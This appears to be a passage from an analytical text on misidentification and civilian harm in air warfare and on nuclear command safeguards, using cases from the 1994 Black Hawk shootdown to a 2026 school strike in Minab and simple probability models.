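Stillion used interviews with the pilots to examine the 33 engagements in which coalition fighters shot down Iraqi fixed-wing aircraft. In 27 of them, AWACS crews located and identified the target before the fighters detected it. On average, the target was more than 70 nautical miles from the fighters when the AWACS crews identified it, and about 42 when the fighters' own radars detected it. Sixteen of the 33 engagements took place beyond visual range, compared with two kills during the Vietnam War.

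Coalition fighters did not shoot down any of their own side's aircraft. That is a good result with so many friendly aircraft in the air, but 16 engagements are too few to show that the rule was safe. Even if one in six long-range kills were a mistake, a run of 16 without one would happen about 5 per cent of the time. Conditions were also favourable, because the coalition knew where the Iraqi air bases were and nobody shot down its radar aircraft.

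### Free, tight and hold

A commander of air defences has to choose between the same two errors for dozens of missile batteries and fighters at once, without time to discuss every track. The commander therefore usually decides in advance by ordering a weapons control status, which can differ between areas and change during the day. The last column of the table applies each status to the 65 silent aircraft on day four, assuming the invented engine test is the only other way to identify them.

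| Status | Crews may fire at | Error the commander accepts | Silent aircraft open to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything not identified as friendly | Shooting down friends | 25 enemies, 40 friends |
| Weapons tight | Only aircraft identified as hostile | Missing some enemies, and hitting a friend if the identification is wrong | 22 or 23 enemies, 2 friends |
| Weapons hold | Only an attacker, in self-defence, or a target that a superior orders them to attack | Letting enemies come close or get past | None until one attacks or an order arrives |

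"Free" makes sense when hardly any friendly aircraft are flying or when a single missed attacker would be catastrophic. A commander might order "hold" along a route when a large strike force is returning and some of its aircraft have damaged transponders. Either order can become dangerous if friendly aircraft change their plans and nobody tells the batteries.

The status also cannot protect an aircraft that a crew has confidently misidentified, as American Patriot crews did in Iraq in 2003 and the crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* did in 1988.

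### The Black Hawks, 14 April 1994

Three years after the Gulf War, American fighters were still patrolling northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. No Iraqi aircraft was allowed to fly north of the 36th parallel. Each day, F-15s were supposed to enter this zone and search it by radar before any other coalition aircraft went in. US Army Black Hawk helicopters also carried people and supplies to Kurdish villages there.

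On 14 April 1994, two Black Hawk helicopters left Zakhu, just inside Iraq, for the city of Irbil. They carried American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser. The crew of an AWACS aircraft over Turkey knew that the helicopters had left, but the pilots of the two F-15s searching the zone did not. The day's air tasking order had "as required" in place of the helicopters' flying times, because their schedules were uncertain.

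*Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, describes what followed. The F-15 pilots detected slow-moving aircraft on radar and tried to identify them by IFF, but got no consistent reply. They twice told the AWACS crew about the unknown contacts, but nobody told them that friendly helicopters were in the area. The Black Hawk crews could not hear these radio calls because they were on a different frequency.

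The IFF equipment had several modes, each with its own kind of code.

| Mode | Type of code | Black Hawks | F-15s |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | General, 32 possible codes | Sent the code for flights outside the zone | The pilots reported no reply |
| II | Specific to one aircraft, 4,096 possible codes | Sent the correct code | The lead pilot had left it out of his briefing |
| IV | Encrypted | Investigators could not establish what they sent | The lead pilot reported a brief friendly reply, then none |

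The president of the Air Force's investigation board said the fighters received no Mode I reply because the helicopters were using the wrong code. GAO rejected this explanation because, with the settings the pilots described, at least some of their attempts should have displayed any Mode I or Mode II reply, whatever its code. The AWACS was receiving friendly returns from the helicopters at the same time. Nobody has explained the failure of Mode IV. On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot reported that his first attempt had produced a friendly Mode IV reply. Nine days later he testified that the reply had lasted only a second and attributed it to a fault.

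The rules then required the pilots to look at the helicopters, and each made one pass. The lead pilot told GAO that his look lasted "between 3 and 4 seconds", and the wingman's lasted two or three. The investigation board judged that the pilots were flying too fast, too high and too far away to make out the helicopters' markings. The Black Hawks had fuel tanks on stub wings, roughly where the Hind, a Soviet-built helicopter that Iraq flew, carries weapons. The lead pilot saw no Iraqi flag and no hostile behaviour. He assumed the helicopters were Iraqi Hinds because they were in the middle of Iraq.

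The lead pilot called the helicopters Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two". He later said he meant only that he could see two helicopters, but the board thought the lead pilot could reasonably have taken the words as confirmation. The lead pilot fired one missile at the rear helicopter, and the wingman, on his instruction, fired one at the other, killing all 26 people aboard the two helicopters.

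The F-15 pilots did not need to fire quickly. The helicopters were flying away from the protected Kurdish area and threatened nobody. The mission director, on the ground in Turkey, thought the F-15s had time to return to Turkish airspace, refuel and still catch the helicopters before they could cross the 36th parallel. The Airborne Command Element, an officer aboard the AWACS, also had the authority to stop the attack. Standing orders required pilots to report to him when they intercepted an unidentified aircraft, but the F-15 pilots did not. He had heard the call for a visual check but was thinking about a possible Iraqi trap, and he did not expect them to fire so soon.

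The pilots had the wrong value for F in the Bayes formula. They believed they were the first coalition aircraft in the zone, so they expected F, the number of friends there, to be zero. If it had been, a silent aircraft would certainly have been hostile, or at least not one of theirs, and even a careless look would have seemed enough. The same belief probably shaped what they saw. The visual pass was meant to be a separate check on the electronic one, but they made it already expecting to find Iraqis.

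### Drift and missing information

Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational scholar, proposed an influential explanation in *Friendly Fire* (2000), which he calls "practical drift". Planners write procedures for situations in which units depend closely on one another. On most days they hardly do, so each unit gradually adopts whatever local practice gets its own work done. Nothing goes wrong, and nobody notices the gap between the practice and the rules. When the units suddenly depend on one another again, each acts on its own habits but assumes that the others are following the written procedure.

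Much of GAO's evidence fits this account. Other Black Hawk pilots said they routinely used the outside code within the zone and nobody had told them it was wrong. The written order gave Modes II and IV as the main means of identifying friends, but the lead F-15 pilot briefed Modes I and IV. He believed the zone was empty because of a rule about who entered first, but the helicopters were already there. The operation had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident, so there had been little sign that these differences were dangerous.

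In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson treats the shootdown as a failure of control. In her account, anyone who controls a process needs a way to give instructions, feedback on what is happening, and a reasonably accurate model of the process. An accident becomes likely when the model is wrong and no feedback corrects it. The F-15 pilots' model did not include friendly helicopters. The AWACS crew had information that could have corrected the pilots but did not connect it to their reports. The Airborne Command Element assumed the pilots would ask before firing. Each of them could have acted sensibly on what they believed and still contributed to the shootdown.

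The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Snook's explanation suggests regularly comparing what units do with what the procedures assume. Leveson's suggests adding feedback that exposes a wrong picture even when someone hasn't followed procedure. The military did some of both. It retrained and recertified every AWACS crew. It also put the helicopters' flight times in the tasking order, gave them radios that could reach the fighters, and required a spoken confirmation that each aircraft's Mode IV was working before it entered the zone.

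Like other accident inquiries, neither account shows how often the same faults do no harm.

Some of the pilots' conduct is also hard to describe as drift. About a week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored the Airborne Command Element's order to break off an interception. The director of air operations then told the F-15 detachment's representative that the Airborne Command Element's word was final. Officials told GAO that discipline among the F-15 pilots was poor. The task force commander thought rivalry with F-16 pilots had added to the haste, because two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later and F-16 pilots had scored the operation's only previous fighter kill.

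Snook and Leveson allow for such personal failings, but they also attribute the failure to the arrangements between units. The Air Force investigated 14 officers and court-martialled one, the AWACS crew's senior director, who was acquitted. Its special task force identified two breakdowns in individual performance: the AWACS crew gave the pilots an inaccurate picture, and the pilots misidentified the helicopters. Both findings are correct, but punishing those officers would not have added the Black Hawks' flight times to the next day's order.

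## Choosing targets and limiting harm to civilians

The F-15 pilots over Iraq in 1994 only had to work out whose helicopters they were looking at, but a commander who wants to bomb a building has to know what the enemy uses it for, who else is inside and who lives next door.

In the winter of 1922–23 jurists from six countries met in The Hague and drafted rules for air warfare. Their draft allowed aircraft to bomb only military objectives, such as troops, depots, arms factories and transport lines in military use. Away from the front, aircraft could not bomb even these if doing so would mean bombing civilians indiscriminately. No state ratified the draft, and it did not specify who should check a target or how sure they had to be.

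In 1941 the British found that their bombers were far too inaccurate at night to obey such a rule. David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant, examined more than 600 photographs that crews had taken on night raids. Of the aircraft whose crews claimed to have attacked their target, only one in three had come within five miles of it, and only one in ten over the industrial Ruhr. An area within five miles of a factory can include most of the surrounding city.

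In February 1942 the Air Ministry told Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. The Chief of the Air Staff added that the aiming points should be built-up areas, not dockyards or aircraft factories. The inaccuracy of night bombing only partly explains this decision, since Britain could have given up bombing German cities at night. Bomber Command also kept attacking city centres after its navigation improved, because its leaders believed this would help win the war.

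### What Article 57 requires

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, turned the general principle into duties for the people who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", and they must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. The attacker must also give civilians effective warning where circumstances permit and, where several targets offer a similar advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least.

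The article sets no numerical threshold for "feasible" or "excessive". Britain and several other states have declared that "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, so a commander with ten minutes is required to check less than one with ten days. It is less clear how much leeway an attacker should get when it set the deadline itself.

The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, although its own military manuals impose similar duties. Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. The American armed forces had already set up a legal advice programme in 1974, after their inquiries into the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, and lawyers now work alongside the planners in the air operations centre. A lawyer can tell a commander that a strike would be unlawful, but the commander makes the decision and is responsible for it.

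### One strike through the American procedure

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the procedure in an instruction on no-strike lists and collateral damage estimation, and versions from 2009 and 2012 are public. Suppose an enemy brigade has moved its headquarters into an office building in a town, 30 metres from a block of flats and 90 metres from a school.

An intelligence officer nominates a building as a target and compiles a folder on its location, its use and what the enemy would lose if it were destroyed. Other analysts then test the evidence. The commander's staff check that the attack would serve the campaign and comply with the law and the rules of engagement.

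Staff also check the building against two lists. The no-strike list contains places that the law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools, places of worship and embassies. The restricted target list contains legitimate targets that crews may attack only under stated conditions, such as a bridge the commander wants to use later. The school is on the no-strike list, and the office building is on neither. This is only weak evidence that the office building is unprotected, because the no-strike list omits any protected building that nobody has recorded.

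A lawyer reviews the folder, usually more than once. Meanwhile, a trained analyst estimates the harm to civilians using up to five levels of analysis, stopping at the first level where no civilians or protected buildings are within the hazard area. The table simplifies the published method, and all its distances are invented.

| Level | What the analyst assesses | Result for the headquarters |
|---|---|---|
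| 1 | The target's identity, and the widest hazard area of the available weapons | 200 m: school and flats both inside |
| 2 | Guided weapons in general, against a target of this size | 120 m: both inside |
| 3 | A particular weapon, here a 500-lb bomb | 80 m: school outside, flats inside |
| 4 | The same bomb with a delayed fuze, so that it explodes inside the building | 45 m: flats still partly inside |
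| 5 | Expected casualties | 3 by day, 10 at night |

At level 5 the analyst calculates

expected casualties = people per square metre × floor area affected × fraction of them harmed

If the hazard area covers 600 square metres of the flats, with one resident per 50 square metres by day and one per 15 at night, it contains 12 people by day and 40 at night. If the blast would harm a quarter of them, the estimate is three people harmed by day and ten at night.

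The estimate determines who can approve the strike. Suppose the air commander may approve strikes with no expected casualties, the theatre commander may approve those with up to five, and only the Secretary of Defense may approve anything higher. The daytime attack goes to the theatre commander and the night attack to the Secretary. But if the planners find that two smaller bombs with a hazard radius of 25 metres would also destroy the headquarters, the flats would be outside the hazard area. The estimate would fall to zero, and the air commander could approve the strike immediately.

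The approval rule therefore gives busy staff a reason to look for the less harmful method, but also to choose optimistic assumptions. An analyst who assumes one resident per 25 square metres at night, instead of one per 15, gets an estimate of six. Assuming that a few more residents are away would lower the estimate enough to keep the decision out of Washington.

The instruction warns that the method does not cover weapons that malfunction or passers-by whom nobody knew about. The estimate would not include pupils walking past the headquarters at eight in the morning unless a planner thought of them, in which case the planner could choose another hour. Staff facing an urgent target must also complete the same steps in minutes, as they had to before the strike on al-Mansur in 2003.

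### Al Firdos and Belgrade

On 13 February 1991 two laser-guided 2,000-pound bombs, each dropped by an American F-117 stealth aircraft, hit a bunker in Baghdad that planners called Al Firdos. The Americans had evidence that the Iraqi government was using the bunker as a command post, but they did not know that several hundred civilians slept there at night. Most estimates of the dead are between 200 and 400. The Iraqis called the building the Amiriyah shelter and denied that it had any military use.

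General Norman Schwarzkopf, the theatre commander, began reviewing every proposed target in Baghdad himself, and General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, questioned the need for each. Aircraft hit only a handful of targets in the city during the rest of the war. Their scrutiny reduced the danger to people in Baghdad mainly by reducing the bombing, since a more senior officer reading the same target folder would still not have known who was sleeping in a bunker.

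In May 1999, during the Kosovo campaign, a B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. George Tenet, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), explained the error to Congress that July. The CIA had wanted to attack a Yugoslav arms procurement office and had its correct street address. An officer estimated the office's location from the addresses of known buildings on parallel streets, assuming that the numbers on its street followed the same pattern. They did not, so he chose a building several hundred metres from the procurement office.

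The later checks did not correct the error. The embassy had moved in 1996, but the databases that reviewers consulted all still listed it in its old building across the river. Satellite pictures confirmed only that there was an office building at the coordinates. One intelligence officer doubted the location and telephoned his concerns to colleagues, but nobody stopped the mission.

The CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six others, and the American agencies updated their records of embassies, hospitals and similar sites. China has never accepted that the attack was a mistake. If Tenet's account is right, the collateral damage estimate could not have caught the error, because it only forecast the harm around a building that everyone took for the procurement office.

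### Fewer deaths in Afghanistan

By 2009 air strikes were turning Afghans against the international force meant to protect them. In a tactical directive that July, the force's commander, General Stanley McChrystal, told leaders to limit air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to be. Troops could still call for such strikes in self-defence when they had no other option.

The United Nations mission in Afghanistan counted civilians killed by air strikes, and the US Air Force's regional command counted the weapons its aircraft released. The last column gives the ratio of the two counts.

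| Year | Civilians killed by air strikes | Weapons released (approximate) | Deaths per 100 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 552 | 5,050 | 10.9 |
| 2009 | 359 | 4,180 | 8.6 |
| 2010 | 171 | 5,100 | 3.4 |

Deaths fell by more than half in 2010 even though aircraft released more weapons. The directive probably contributed, but McChrystal's predecessor had already tightened the rules in 2008, and the fighting changed as tens of thousands more American troops arrived. The two counts also do not cover exactly the same attacks, since the United Nations included those by army helicopters.

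The exception for self-defence was a weak point. In September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck in a riverbed near Kunduz. A German colonel, Georg Klein, told American pilots that his troops were in contact with the enemy, although no German troops were near the tankers. The pilots offered to fly low over the crowd to scatter it, but he refused. The bombs they then dropped killed dozens of civilians who had come to collect fuel.

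Many soldiers complained that the directive put them in more danger, especially where junior commanders had added their own restrictions. General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal in 2010, kept the limits but forbade subordinates to tighten them without his approval.

### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, American forces were expecting another attack. Drone operators had intelligence about a white Toyota, and they followed one for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He spent the day driving colleagues around the city and loading containers of water, which the operators mistook for explosives. When he reached home, a drone fired a missile that killed him and nine relatives, seven of them children.

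Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law. He attributed the mistake to poor communication and confirmation bias, with the staff interpreting each new observation to fit what they already believed. The video showed a child at the house two minutes before launch, though Said thought a viewer who didn't know what to look for could easily miss the child. He recommended assigning someone in the strike cell to argue against the prevailing interpretation.

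In Kabul, eight hours of watching made the staff more confident without giving them any independent evidence, though watching for that long would normally count as careful verification. The F-15 pilots' visual pass had much the same effect in 1994.

The Biden administration responded by creating teams to reduce civilian harm. The teams map where civilians live and gather, judge who is likely to be present, and suggest less dangerous ways to carry out a strike.

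### Thresholds and the errors they miss

Critics object that a casualty threshold makes killing civilians a bureaucratic routine. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, the air commander, said afterwards that they had proposed more than 50 such strikes and Rumsfeld had approved them all. The political scientist Neta Crawford argues in *Accountability for Killing* (2013) that an organisation is morally responsible for deaths it can foresee and plans to accept, even when each strike is lawful.

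An order can also immediately raise the number of civilians that officers may endanger in a strike. The New York Times reported in 2024 that after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians, though strikes that endangered so many had previously been rare. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it continued to obey the law.

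Practitioners reply that the number only determines who must review a strike. A strike below the threshold can still be disproportionate, and its commander must then refuse it. They add that without a shared number, each commander would use a private one. They are right about how the rule is meant to work, but Rumsfeld's record suggests that senior review may not stop any strikes. However, staff may have sent him only the 50 proposals they expected him to accept, and the number they dropped cannot be determined from Moseley's total.

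The law professor Gregory McNeal, using American military data from Afghanistan, reports that fewer than 1 per cent of pre-planned strikes that went through the estimation process harmed civilians. Misidentification caused 70 per cent of those cases, malfunctioning weapons 22 per cent, and a decision to attack despite the expected harm 8 per cent. CNAS gives a lower share for misidentification, but its figure covers all civilian casualties that US forces caused. It adds that human operators made most of those misidentifications.

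These figures weaken the charge that thresholds cause most civilian deaths, but they strengthen another criticism, that the estimate assumes the target is what the folder describes. If p is the chance that it is not, then

expected deaths = (1 − p) × C + p × M

where C is the number of civilians who would die if the identification is right, and M the number who would die if it is wrong. Suppose that the two smaller bombs bring C down to zero for the headquarters in the office building. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the brigade moved out last month and 20 office workers moved back in, all of whom the bombs would kill, the expected number of deaths is one.

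Better weapons reduce C but don't change p. Because the level of approval depends on C, a fairly junior commander can approve a strike with a low estimate of C even when the identification is doubtful. American rules require positive identification, but they set no numerical standard for it and do not require higher-level approval when the evidence is old.

Military data may miss the same errors, because a force that believes it has hit a headquarters has little reason to go back and check for civilian deaths. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of 103 air strikes in northern Iraq for a 2017 New York Times Magazine investigation. They found that about one in five strikes had killed civilians, 31 times the rate that the American-led coalition acknowledged. Their sample covered one region in one war, so the ratio may not apply elsewhere.

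### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, from Straight Arrow News, cites Amnesty International's figure of 156 dead, including 120 children, and Iranian state media's figure of at least 168 children and 14 teachers.

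The missiles hit the site planners had targeted. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a Guard facility. Satellite pictures show a fence and a separate entrance by 2016, and brightly painted walls and play markings by 2018. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes and recorded them, but in a system that was not connected to the main database.

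Investigators and reporters agree on that much, but they differ on why nobody caught the error in 2026. Three sources told CNN that the targeting platform carried warnings about out-of-date records and that senior commanders set them aside to move quickly. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays this account and adds that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, which left fixed sites largely unchecked. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that planners used satellite pictures about seven years old that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the commercial pictures from 2018, unless the planners' images were older or less clear, or nobody examined them closely.

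Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the attack, had relied too much on artificial intelligence. Central Command was using Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders. Staff used it to do much of the work on target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding problems in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

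No public evidence shows that Maven misidentified the school or chose it independently. The wrong label was in the database years earlier, and people approved the strike. The officials claim only that staff trusted the software to make a check it may never have been designed to make. That claim rests on anonymous accounts and does not fit easily with CNN's report, because the officials describe staff waiting for a warning, while CNN describes commanders ignoring warnings. Both could have happened if the warnings were in one system and the staff were looking at another. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and it has already found some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the matter.

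Speed made every weakness worse. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If 1 per cent of the target folders were wrong, more than ten of those targets would have been wrong. The United States created much of the time pressure itself, because it chose when to start the war.

There were also fewer people to check targets. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had cut the civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. In a letter published on 8 October, members of Congress said the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had gone from over 30 staff to seven (Office of Rep. Crow, 2026). No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were never compulsory, and the officials could not tell whether one would have revealed the school.

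A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. According to the mission, they had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not verify it adequately. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg described an old label that nobody corrected. Both accounts may be true, but the American evidence is still secret.

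The Pentagon has not publicly accepted responsibility and says its investigation continues, but officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. Hegseth's advisers plan to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both houses of Congress are considering provisions to force its release.

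### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The Pentagon approved its revised targeting doctrine in April, weeks after it announced the Minab investigation. Bloomberg reviewed the document, which is not public, and could not determine whether it reflects lessons from Iran. The Joint Staff said the doctrine was the result of several years' work.

A new chapter on the future contains a forecast of AI starting actions while people monitor them. The chapter describes current practice as having a human in the loop, so the change would put people on the loop instead. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, which describes present systems and does not contradict the forecast.

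According to NDTV, the doctrine also warns the military against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. New material covers reducing harm to civilians, but the Pentagon has dismissed most of the staff who did that work.

Under the doctrine, AI is also expected to improve the evidence on a target, for example by comparing data from several sources. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing target lists with public sites such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. Such a check might have caught the mistaken label at Minab, where the school operated openly. But it would help only if commanders were willing to delay a strike because of a warning, and CNN reported that commanders at the start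 of the Iran war went ahead despite warnings.

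## Keeping nuclear weapons ready but under lock

A nuclear weapon fired by mistake could destroy a city and start a war that destroys many more. Yet crews must be able to fire within minutes of an order, because an enemy who thought they could not might attack first.

Leaders demand that nuclear weapons always work when ordered and never otherwise, which the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the "always/never dilemma". A measure that helps meet one demand often makes the other harder to meet. The blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear accidents, as writing that the American commands "have been asked to do the impossible".

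### Two people and a code

The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or to launch one alone. Suppose one officer in 10,000 would fire without an order, and one in 100 would fail to fire when ordered. (These rates are invented.) If two officers must act together, then

chance of an unauthorised launch = (1/10,000)² = 1 in 100 million

chance that an ordered launch fails = 1 − (99/100)² = about 2 in 100

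The rule makes an unauthorised launch 10,000 times less likely but nearly doubles the chance that an ordered launch will fail. Planners can make up for that by letting a second pair of officers fire the same weapon. Both pairs would fail only about once in 2,500 orders, while the chance of an unauthorised launch would rise to 1 in 50 million. But these figures hold only if officers err independently, and two officers who believe the same false warning will make the same mistake.

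By 1960 the United States kept thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them on allied aircraft guarded by a lone American sentry. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for the weapons assigned to NATO. The lock keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters a code, which a higher authority holds until it decides to release the weapon. A thief, an ally or a rebellious crew that seized a weapon could not use it without the code.

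The lock also stops a loyal crew if an attack destroys the headquarters that holds the code. The US Navy did not put such locks on its missile submarines during the Cold War because a submerged submarine may be hard to reach. Instead, it required several crew members to act together to launch. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the Air Force kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until the 1970s so that a missing code could never delay a launch. The Air Force denies ever using such a code.

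### Bombers that turn back

In the 1950s, Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American long-range bombers, feared that a surprise attack would destroy them on the ground. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, SAC set out to keep a third of its aircraft loaded, with crews ready for immediate take-off. To escape on short warning, the bombers had to take off before anyone could be sure the warning was real.

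SAC's answer was "fail safe", or positive control. Crews flew towards their targets up to a set point, then turned back unless they received a valid "go" order. The pilot and two other crewmen had to authenticate the order, according to Time's *SAC's Deadly Daily Dozen*.

Strategic Air Command (SAC) required its bombers to turn back unless they received an order to attack. In 1958 the Air Force's chief of staff reported that the order had reached 95 per cent of the aircraft in tests (Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*), so in a real war about five bombers in every 100 would have turned for home. SAC accepted that loss because, if crews had attacked unless recalled, the same radio failures would have sent about five in every 100 on to bomb the Soviet Union after a false alarm.

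The chief of staff exaggerated when he told his colleagues that bombers could take off on a false alert "without the slightest risk". The Soviet Union might have mistaken a mass take-off for an attack, and bombers sometimes crash.

SAC also began keeping armed bombers in the air. The National Security Archive, a private research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes a trial from September to December 1958 in which B-52s from Maine flew continuously over Canada and Greenland. From 1961 SAC always kept a general in the air too, in a converted tanker full of radios, to direct the force if missiles destroyed the headquarters on the ground.

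Keeping a dozen bombers in the air all year takes about 105,000 flying hours. Even at one crash per 100,000 hours (an invented rate), SAC could expect to lose about one nuclear-armed bomber a year.

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its tanker over Palomares in Spain, killing seven of the 11 airmen aboard the two planes. Three of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs hit the ground, and the conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium over farmland. The Navy took until April to recover the fourth from the sea. More than 1,600 Air Force personnel worked on the cleanup, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome*.

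Two years later, on 21 January 1968, another B-52 caught fire near Thule, an American base in Greenland, and crashed onto the sea ice. The explosives in all four bombs went off and contaminated the ice. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, because the bombs were designed so that an accidental blast would not set off the nuclear reaction. SAC then stopped flying armed bombers on airborne alert. By then the United States also had missiles in silos and on submarines that could survive a surprise attack, so it gave up less by ending these flights than it would have in 1958.

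### Authority granted in advance

SAC's crews could wait for the President's decision because their flights took hours, but air defence crews had much less time. In the earlier example of a jet bomber flying at 600 mph, even radar that detected it 160 miles out left only two minutes to decide, so a five-minute call to the White House would have taken too long.

A panel of scientists under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised this problem with President Dwight Eisenhower in February 1955. The panel wanted nuclear warheads to become the main armament of the air defences, because a large blast could make up for poor aim. It also asked for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". Eisenhower granted that authority on 18 April 1956, as the National Security Archive (2010) recounts from declassified papers. Such authority, which holds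 only under stated conditions, is called pre-delegation.

The arrangement was meant to be secret, but in September 1957 General Earle Partridge, who commanded the air defences, told U.S. News & World Report that if a hostile aircraft was in the system, he could fire without asking anyone. He added that his staff would probably be "on the phone talking to people when the thing went off".

By 1961 air defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal, and many were near the cities they protected. On 7 June 1960 fire engulfed a nuclear-armed BOMARC missile in New Jersey, four days after the site had passed a safety inspection. Checks outside the base found no radiation.

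In May 1957, Eisenhower approved a wider authorisation that let a few top commanders use nuclear weapons if the United States or a major American force came under attack and there was no time or no way to reach the President. Their authority lasted only until they could reach him or his successor. Officials spent years drafting the instructions, and *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) shows that Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording. He said that giving the power to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven officers to read the instructions.

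The wording mattered because someone would have to apply it in minutes. James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, reviewed a 1958 draft for unresolved points (Lay, in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*). The draft defined an attack as a major assault that posed an immediate and vital threat, but it gave the example of a single submarine trying to slip into a major American harbour. It also let commanders assume that an unidentified attacker belonged to the Soviet bloc or China. Lay asked whether the attacker might instead come from a Middle Eastern country.

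Washington could withdraw this kind of authority, as it did in part during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the defences around Florida to use only conventional warheads unless attacks elsewhere showed that a wider war had begun. General John Gerhart, the air defence commander, replied that most batteries of Nike-Hercules anti-aircraft missiles had no conventional warheads. Staff checked and found that he was mostly right, though 34 sites had two each. The unit on its way to Florida did carry conventional warheads, but elsewhere changing the missiles would have taken much longer than changing the orders.

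Giles David Arceneaux, a political scientist, argues that delegating nuclear authority early in a crisis makes the crisis less stable. More people can then start a nuclear war, and each of them has a narrower view of events than the President. But if only the President could order a nuclear strike, an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing one person.

### Missiles that nobody can recall

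Bombers could take off on a doubtful warning before anyone had decided whether to attack. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so that decision has to come before launch.

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. *Launch on Warning* (Burr 2001) reports that the first American warning radars gave about 15 minutes' notice. In the 1970s, satellites that detect the heat of a launch raised this to between 25 and 30 minutes, although a missile from a submarine near the coast would arrive much sooner. The President would get only about three to seven minutes of that time to decide. Staff and crews needed the rest to check the warning, assemble a conference, send out the order and launch.

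In 1960 planners at the National Security Council doubted that the United States should ever fire "irrecallable" missiles on a system's warning alone. They preferred to wait for detectors to register nuclear explosions. According to a witness, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara agreed and said that the country would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to survive an attack and still retaliate.

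The war plan nevertheless included a launch-under-attack option by 1979. William Odom, an Army officer on the White House staff, objected that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the missiles would strike empty Soviet silos (National Security Archive (2019)).

Odom's first objection is easier to judge with the same reasoning that applies to silent aircraft. If real attacks happen r times a year on average, and convincing false alarms a times a year, then

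chance that an alarm is real = r ÷ (r + a)

Suppose the chance of an attack in a quiet year is 1 in 1,000 and the warning system produces two convincing false alarms that year. An alarm then has about one chance in 2,000 of being real. If a second, independent kind of sensor detects every real attack and rejects all but one in 1,000 false alarms, an alarm it confirms has one chance in three of being real. In a crisis that raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 10, the figure would be 98 per cent. A false alarm is therefore most dangerous in a crisis, because officers then have good reason to believe it.

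### Four false warnings

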